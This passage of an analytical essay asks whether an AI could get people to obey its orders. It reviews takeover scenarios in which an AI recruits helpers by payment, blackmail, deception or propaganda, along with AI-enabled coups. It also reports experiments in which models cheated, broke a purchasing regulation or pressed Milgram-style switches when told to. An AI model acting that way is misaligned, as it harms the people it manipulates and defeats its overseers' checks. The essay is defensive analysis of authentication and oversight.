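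Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilization. An AI that good at manipulating people would get its way more or less by definition, so we can't learn from the scenario how hard it would be to get people to obey. The guide also quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring a similar gain in power. Davis points out that most of the growth in brain size came before humans appeared and brought no spectacular increase in power. He suggests that a superintelligent computer might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse, more intelligent but not correspondingly more powerful.

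In *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), a Nautilus extract from his book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that an AI would not need robots if it could "entice or coerce people to do its physical bidding". It might pay them, blackmail them or win them over with propaganda. Ord notes that human criminals have already done such things using only the internet. He also compares the AI to Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan, who gained power by using words to convince millions of others to fight for them. Because their followers knew whom they were following, the comparison is better support for the idea that an AI could become a leader than for the idea that people would obey it without knowing it was there.

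In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky asks whether AIs could overthrow humanity even if they were no cleverer than people. He assumes rather than argues that they would want to and would cooperate with each other. He estimates that whoever trains the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for a year, or something like 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies might still want human allies, whom they could recruit through deception, threats or sincere promises to treat them well later.

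None of the three relies mainly on routine orders. An AI doesn't need authority over someone it pays to do an odd job, like the painter at Andon Market. The accumulation argument concerns an organization whose members already obey, so evidence about the zone of indifference is much more relevant to it than to Ord's or Karnofsky's scenarios.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar start from nearly the opposite view of human obedience. They argue that anyone who wanted to seize power has so far needed many people to cooperate, and that those people's ability to refuse has been an important check. They worry that AI could remove this check by doing the work of soldiers and officials, so that a small group, or even one leader, could take over a country without them.

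Some historical evidence supports the claim that refusal has been a check. In August 1991, hard-line Soviet officials tried to take power in Moscow, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Ord could still be right that an AI would find willing helpers, because paying a few hundred strangers for odd jobs is much easier than getting soldiers to attack a parliament they can see.

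But the Moscow coup also counts against the accumulation argument, because the plotters would have had less trouble if routine orders could disguise any undertaking. Some undertakings include a step that nobody can pass off as routine, and those are likely to fail unless the people who must take it are willing, or a machine can take it instead. This makes the loss of the human check that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe more worrying than the chance that a clerk will move boxes without asking why.

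Elkus doubts that an AI could get people to do what it wanted. He borrows the term "friction" from the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz for the way plans go wrong in practice, and thinks other people are its greatest source. Vladimir Putin commanded a whole state when he planned the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, yet his subordinates told him what he wanted to hear and the plan failed. Public health agencies had far more information than any member of the public, but could not get Americans to wear masks. Elkus complains that in stories about an AI takeover, only the humans face friction. He regards the stories as bad science fiction for this reason, though he doesn't think it refutes them.

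His examples are mostly of people who had a reason to resist or mislead, whereas the depot clerk has no objection to putting the saline in bay 6. But friction doesn't require hostility. Suppose people carry out each order correctly 98 per cent of the time, and otherwise forget it, misread it or put the saline in bay 7 and press "done". The chance that they carry out all 500 correctly is then about 1 in 24,000, by the same arithmetic that makes a query likely. Organizations cope because managers check and correct the work. An AI could do that too, but each correction is another order that somebody might ask about.

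### When the recipient is an AI agent

Some of the 500 orders may go to AI agents rather than people, and agents seem readier than people to carry out a bad one. Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions for somebody else to report their die rolls, then gave the instructions to human volunteers and language models. Both nearly always followed the honest instructions. When the instruction was to cheat as much as possible, 42 per cent of the humans and 93 per cent of the responses from GPT-4 complied, according to a summary by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research. In a similar game about evading tax, 26 per cent of the humans and 61 per cent of the machine agents complied. The three other models tested also mostly cheated when told to, but all four are now well out of date. An explicit ban on misreporting, added to the end of the instructions,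 reduced cheating more than a general reminder about honesty.

A claim of authority can also influence newer models, although not always. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested 12 models, most of them open-weight, as a purchasing assistant. The assistant's instructions mentioned an environmental regulation, and the suppliers with the right certificate charged nearly twice as much as the others. When the instructions also included a manager's blanket permission to choose any supplier, compliance with the regulation fell to zero in 15 of 48 combinations of model and penalty. Some models resisted better when an employee in the chat claimed the right to overrule the regulation. A deadline reduced compliance more than any claim of authority did. When the rule was neutrally worded and weakly enforced, a deadline lowered compliance to 9 per cent or less in every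 model. The study had no human comparison group, and a human buyer in a hurry might also have ignored the certificate.

Another experiment from 2026 put 11 open-weight models in the place of Milgram's teacher, with 12 switches instead of 30. Most of them reached or came close to the last switch, though one, Kimi K2.5, never pressed it. In some sessions, the researchers deleted the models' comments from the record and left only the switches they had pressed. On average, models then went to the end in about 11 of 30 sessions, compared with 7 to 8 when they could still read their earlier doubts. The researchers did not test whether the difference was statistically significant. If it is real, it matters for long chains of orders, because software that passes work between agents often shortens the record to save money and may drop an earlier agent's hesitation.

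Agents do leave an auditor more to read than a clerk who moves the boxes without comment. In 96 per cent of the violations that Okamoto and colleagues classified, the agent mentioned the regulation in its reply before recommending a supplier that broke it. Asking "can you double-check that?" often made it change its answer. In the other 4 per cent, the agent discussed only price, quality or delivery, and two of the four most compliant models did this most often.

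## How can an organization make the source of an order checkable?

An agent's written reply helps an auditor only if the auditor can tell which agent wrote it and who set it to work. A depot clerk who doubts an order about saline needs much the same information. A check on an order can answer three separate questions:

- Who sent it?
- May that office give an order of this kind?
- Did an AI decide what the order should be?

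*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) sets out a theory of how a computer can identify who made a request. It calls this "authentication" and uses "authorization" for deciding whether to trust that source with the request. Barnard's rule about authenticating orders covers both, but not whether an AI decided the content.

Suppose the shift manager asks the depot's AI planner where to put forty boxes of saline, reads "bay 6" on her screen and types the order to the clerk. The order passes any check on the sender or the office, and nobody could tell from the message that the planner suggested the bay.

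### Calling back on a known number

In a call-back, the recipient confirms an order through a channel that the apparent sender did not choose. A finance clerk who gets an emailed request for a payment would do the following:

1. Stop, and ignore any telephone number or link in the message.
2. Look up the sender's number in the organization's own directory.
3. Ring it and read back the details that matter, such as the amount and the account.
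4. Pay only if the person confirms them.

Confirming a request by telephone works because a thief who has broken into the finance director's email can answer an email asking whether the request is real, but usually can't answer the director's telephone. A call would probably have saved Arup's money, since the employee there discovered the fraud by contacting headquarters.

A rule that makes the call compulsory also spares people the awkward decision of whether to make it. A clerk who must ring about every payment above £10,000 doesn't risk insulting the boss by seeming suspicious, as the Ferrari executive did.

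A call-back fails if the thief has altered the directory or diverted the line, or if nobody answers and the clerk pays anyway. It doesn't protect against a bad order from a real director. It also won't reveal an AI's part in the decision, because the shift manager who copied the AI planner's answer will truthfully confirm that she wants the saline in bay 6. And if an AI answers her telephone at the depot at night, the clerk may reach the same system that chose the bay.

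### Requiring two approvals

Dual approval requires two employees to complete a payment. One enters it, and the software holds it until the other, using a separate login, checks it against the invoice or contract and releases it. The software must prevent the person who entered the payment from releasing it.

If two employees check each payment, each misses one bad payment in ten, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in a hundred. But if the second employee trusts the first and releases half of the payments without reading them, the second will miss 55 per cent of the bad payments that the first missed, and the pair will miss 5.5 in a hundred.

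Two approvers are also little better than one if they rely on the same false evidence. Arup's fake video meeting could have convinced them both. They could also be conspirators, or both ask the same AI model whether the payment looks right. Dual approval won't show that an AI decided on the payment either, unless somebody adds a question about that to the form.

### Signing orders digitally

A digital signature lets a computer check where a message came from without a telephone call. At the depot it would work like this:

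1. The shift manager's computer creates a pair of linked numbers, a private key that she keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have.
2. The depot issues a certificate stating that the public key belongs to the shift manager.
3. When she sends an order, her computer reduces the text to a short digest and uses the private key to turn the digest into a signature.
4. The clerk's scanner uses the public key to check the signature against the text. If somebody has changed "bay 6" to "bay 7" on the way, the check fails.

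Lampson and colleagues point out that even when a signed message comes from an untrusted place, the recipient can be just as confident that the signer sent it. A forged face or voice doesn't help an impostor who lacks the key.

A key can also belong to a job position. Lampson and colleagues allow for a position whose authority passes to different people at different times, so recipients could fully check the source of an order from "the shift manager's desk" even if it names no one.

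The signature shows only that somebody used the key. A driver who finds the manager's computer unlocked can sign as the manager. A thief can resend a genuine old order unless each order carries a date or number and the scanner rejects repeats. If the manager lets the planner use her key to save time, everything it writes will carry her valid signature, whether or not she has read it.

### How the United States authenticates a nuclear order

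The US president alone can authorize the use of the country's nuclear weapons and doesn't need military advisers or Congress to agree, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020), a briefing for members of Congress. The officers who would carry out a launch therefore need to know that the order came from the president.

According to the Congressional Research Service (2020), the president identifies himself to officers at the Pentagon with codes unique to him, which he carries at all times on a card called the "biscuit". He then sends the launch order to the Pentagon and to Strategic Command, which would carry it out. The defense secretary might confirm that the order came from the president, but an officer in the Pentagon's command centre could do this instead.

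The secretary confirms who gave the order but does not approve or veto it.

A launch order must also be legal. The Congressional Research Service (2021) expects that officers' doubts about legality would more likely lead to consultation with the president and a changed order than to refusal. They might have little time to consult, because analysts estimate that a president responding to an incoming attack would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). Checking a code in that time is far easier than arguing about whether the attack is real or how to respond.

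Even this narrow check needs a lot of equipment. Lampson and colleagues say it is very hard to make a source of information both highly secure and highly available. Nuclear command has to be both. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) reports that it relies on a network that some estimate at 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, which must keep working during an attack.

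These checks establish that an order is authentic, but not that it is wise. The codes would work just as well for a president who had misread the warning or adopted an AI's recommendation without much thought.

### Showing the chain of delegation

When an order passes through several people and machines, a single name at the top hides most of its history. Lampson and colleagues suggested that a computer receiving a request might want to see "Abadi working through a remote machine" rather than simply "Abadi", because the machines along the way may not be equally trustworthy. They worked out a notation for such chains, in which *A* and *B* can be people, offices, machines or programs:

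- *A* ⇒ *B*, or "*A* speaks for *B*", means that if *A* makes a statement, we can treat *B* as having made it.
- *A* | *B*, or "*A* quoting *B*", means that *A* reports a statement as *B*'s. *A* could be mistaken or lying.
- *B* for *A* means that *B* acts on behalf of *A*, after *A* has delegated the right to do so and *B* has accepted.

If the shift manager (*M*) lets the planner (*P*) use her key, she in effect lets it speak for her (*P* ⇒ *M*). The clerk then sees an order from *M* and can't tell that the planner was involved. If the planner has its own key and she delegates to it, the same order arrives as *P* for *M*, and the clerk can see both the program that issued it and the person it acts for. A bare quotation, *P* | *M*, should carry less weight, because it shows only that the planner attributes the order to the manager.

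In the main example in *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, a user runs an accounting program that needs to read a file on another machine. The request identifies the workstation, its operating system, the accounting program and the user, and the file's owner can grant access to that combination. The same user might be denied access when using a different program. The depot could likewise accept an order from *P* for *M* if it is to move stock, but accept an order to destroy stock only from *M*.

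Lampson and colleagues also made delegations expire after about 30 minutes unless the person or machine that granted them renewed them. Barnard thought an organization could run for some time with an office vacant if nobody knew, and an AI planner could easily keep an organization running while a manager's office was vacant. If the manager's delegation to the planner lapsed at the end of each shift unless the manager renewed it, the planner's orders would lose their authority soon after the manager left.

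A chain can be wrong if a machine misreports which program it is running. Lampson and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who trusts a machine to run a program also has to trust it to identify that program correctly. Their system can identify the exact version of a program from a digest of its text, which would have shown the staff of Andon Market when Luna moved to a new model. But an AI agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions and memory, so people learn less from knowing its version than they would with accounting software. The chain would also leave out the planner if the manager read its answer and typed the order herself.

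Regulators have begun to ask for something similar from AI agents. The European Commission (2026) states in guidance on the EU's AI Act that an agent that may deal with people must disclose that it is artificial and name the person it acts for, which is roughly *B* for *A*. The Commission also mentions that agents could prove this with electronic certificates of their identity and of what they may do. The digital identity wallets that the EU is introducing for people, and similar ones it has proposed for businesses, could hold these certificates.

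For now, verifiable credentials are an example of good practice, which agents should follow "to the extent feasible". They would also do little against an agent that leaves them out, because missing credentials are a warning sign only where nearly everyone else has them. The maintainer who received malicious code from invented people in July 2026 would have learned only that the contributors had no credentials, which is also true of most honest volunteers.

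### Does the law require a label on each order?

No law described here requires a visible label on every order that an AI system gives to a worker. Most require a general notice.

| Rule | Date | What it requires | Label on each order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems at work | From 2 December 2027 | Employers tell workers that a system will be used on them | No |
| EU AI Act, systems that interact with people | From 2 August 2026 | Providers design systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI | Usually one notice is enough |
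| EU AI Act, generated content | From 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for older systems | Providers put a machine-readable mark on what their systems generate | Yes, but people can't see it |
| EU Platform Work Directive | National laws due by 2 December 2026 | Platforms give workers information about automated systems | No |

The AI Act's *Article 26*, as published by the European Commission, requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system in the workplace. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 92*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, refers to information on the system's "planned deployment". A worker could therefore get one notice in January and follow the system's orders all year without getting another.

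The Act counts an AI system as high-risk if, among other things, it allocates tasks based on workers' behaviour or personal traits, so a planner that assigns work purely by stock levels may not qualify. The duty was also due to begin in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed it by 16 months, to December 2027. Systems already on the market by then come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private depot that installs a planner now may therefore never have to tell its clerks about it.

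Article 26 also requires organizations to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months if the logs are under their control. These logs may help more than the notice in tracing an individual order, but only after the fact.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) confirm that the rule on systems that interact with people already applies. An agent would now break this rule if it interviewed job applicants in the EU and, like Luna, revealed that it was an AI only when asked. The Commission gives an AI label at the top of an email written by an agent as one example of proper disclosure. It thinks a vague word such as "assistant" or a sentence in the terms and conditions is not enough.

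Ordinary work instructions can fall outside this rule. The Commission exempts text that a person has properly reviewed and sent, so the order the shift manager approves counts as hers. It also considers disclosure unnecessary when trained staff knowingly use an internal assistant, because the AI is obvious to them. And the rule covers only systems capable of a two-way exchange. The Commission excludes simple route-planning tools and background systems whose output people merely see. This exclusion may cover a scanner that shows the clerk an order and accepts only "done", but the Commission also counts AI actions that elicit a human response as possible interaction, so it isn't certain that the scanner is exempt.

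The machine-readable mark attaches to individual pieces of text, so an employer could in principle set up its email system to detect the mark and display a warning. But a mark stored alongside the text disappears when somebody retypes the order, and an instruction as short as "saline to bay 6" leaves little room to hide a mark in the choice of words.

The Platform Work Directive covers people who find work through apps. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that there are about 43 million of them in the EU. The directive gives them the right to be informed about automated systems, to have a person review significant decisions, and to contest decisions that affect their working conditions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026). A courier could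 therefore ask for a person to review an important decision, but each delivery order would still appear on the screen without a label showing who or what issued it.

Most couriers can't use these rights yet. A directive requires governments to pass national laws, and Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* that all but four of the 27 member states missed the deadline. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli named three of the four: Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. The fourth seems to be Lithuania, which Haász (2026) lists with the other three in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*.

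U.S. states have mostly focused on decisions about whether someone gets or keeps a job. A 2024 amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires employers to notify employees when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, discipline and discharge. This too is notice that the employer uses AI for a certain purpose, and it doesn't require a label on routine orders, such as an instruction to move boxes.

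### What checking costs

If the depot issues 10,000 orders a month and a call-back takes three minutes, confirming every order would take 500 hours a month. That is about three people's full working time, not counting the time of the managers who answer. Much of the value of the zone of indifference is that it saves an organization this work.

A check is worth making when the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost:

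*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the order is false, *L* is the loss if somebody carries it out, *d* is the chance that the check catches it, and *c* is the cost of the check. Suppose one order in 10,000 is false, a call-back catches 80 per cent of the false ones, and each call costs £2. On average, the call saves less than half a penny on an order about bays, where a mistake costs £50 of somebody's time, and £40 on a payment of £500,000.

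This is why organizations usually reserve call-backs and second approvals for acts that are expensive or hard to undo. The clerk can retrieve saline that was sent to the wrong bay, but not saline that has been incinerated.

However, anyone who knows the limit can stay below it. If payments above £10,000 need a call, a thief can ask for £9,900 five times. A planner might also, for innocent reasons, divide a disposal order into lots that are each below the limit. A second limit, on the total for each account or type of stock, would catch both cases.

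Digital signatures avoid most of the labour because the scanner does the checking, but somebody still has to issue the keys, cancel them when people leave and deal with breakdowns. Lampson and colleagues recommend that a system be "fail-secure", meaning that when an untrusted part breaks, the system may refuse a request it should have granted but will not grant one it should have refused. Andon Market's payment arrangements worked this way when Luna went offline and the employee on duty couldn't take the visitors' money. A shop can afford to lose the sale of two mugs, but if the depot's scanner can't confirm an urgent order for a hospital that has run out of saline, refusing it could do more harm than obeying a false one. The clerk therefore needs someone to phone when the scanner can't confirm an order.

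### Would a label change what people do?

In the coins task, people followed an AI's rule as readily as a human's. If the same is true at work, labelling routine orders as AI-generated will have little effect on obedience. A label might matter more for unethical orders, which people in earlier experiments obeyed less when they came from an AI supervisor.

People may also get so used to the labels that they stop seeing them. The Commission warns of this "banner blindness", which is partly why it usually asks for only one notice. If the planner issues nearly all of the depot's orders, the clerk will soon learn nothing new from seeing "AI-generated" on every one. A label that appeared only when the planner had departed from the usual routine, or when no person had reviewed an order to destroy stock, would be rarer and more useful.

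Naming a responsible person may help the clerk more than the label "AI". A clerk who sees "planner, for the shift manager" knows to check the order with the shift manager rather than the planner.

Labels can also help when the clerk ignores them. If the small hospital calls to say its saline has stopped coming, a supervisor can search the records for every order the planner issued on that route, cancel those that nobody has carried out yet, and find out who last renewed the planner's delegation.
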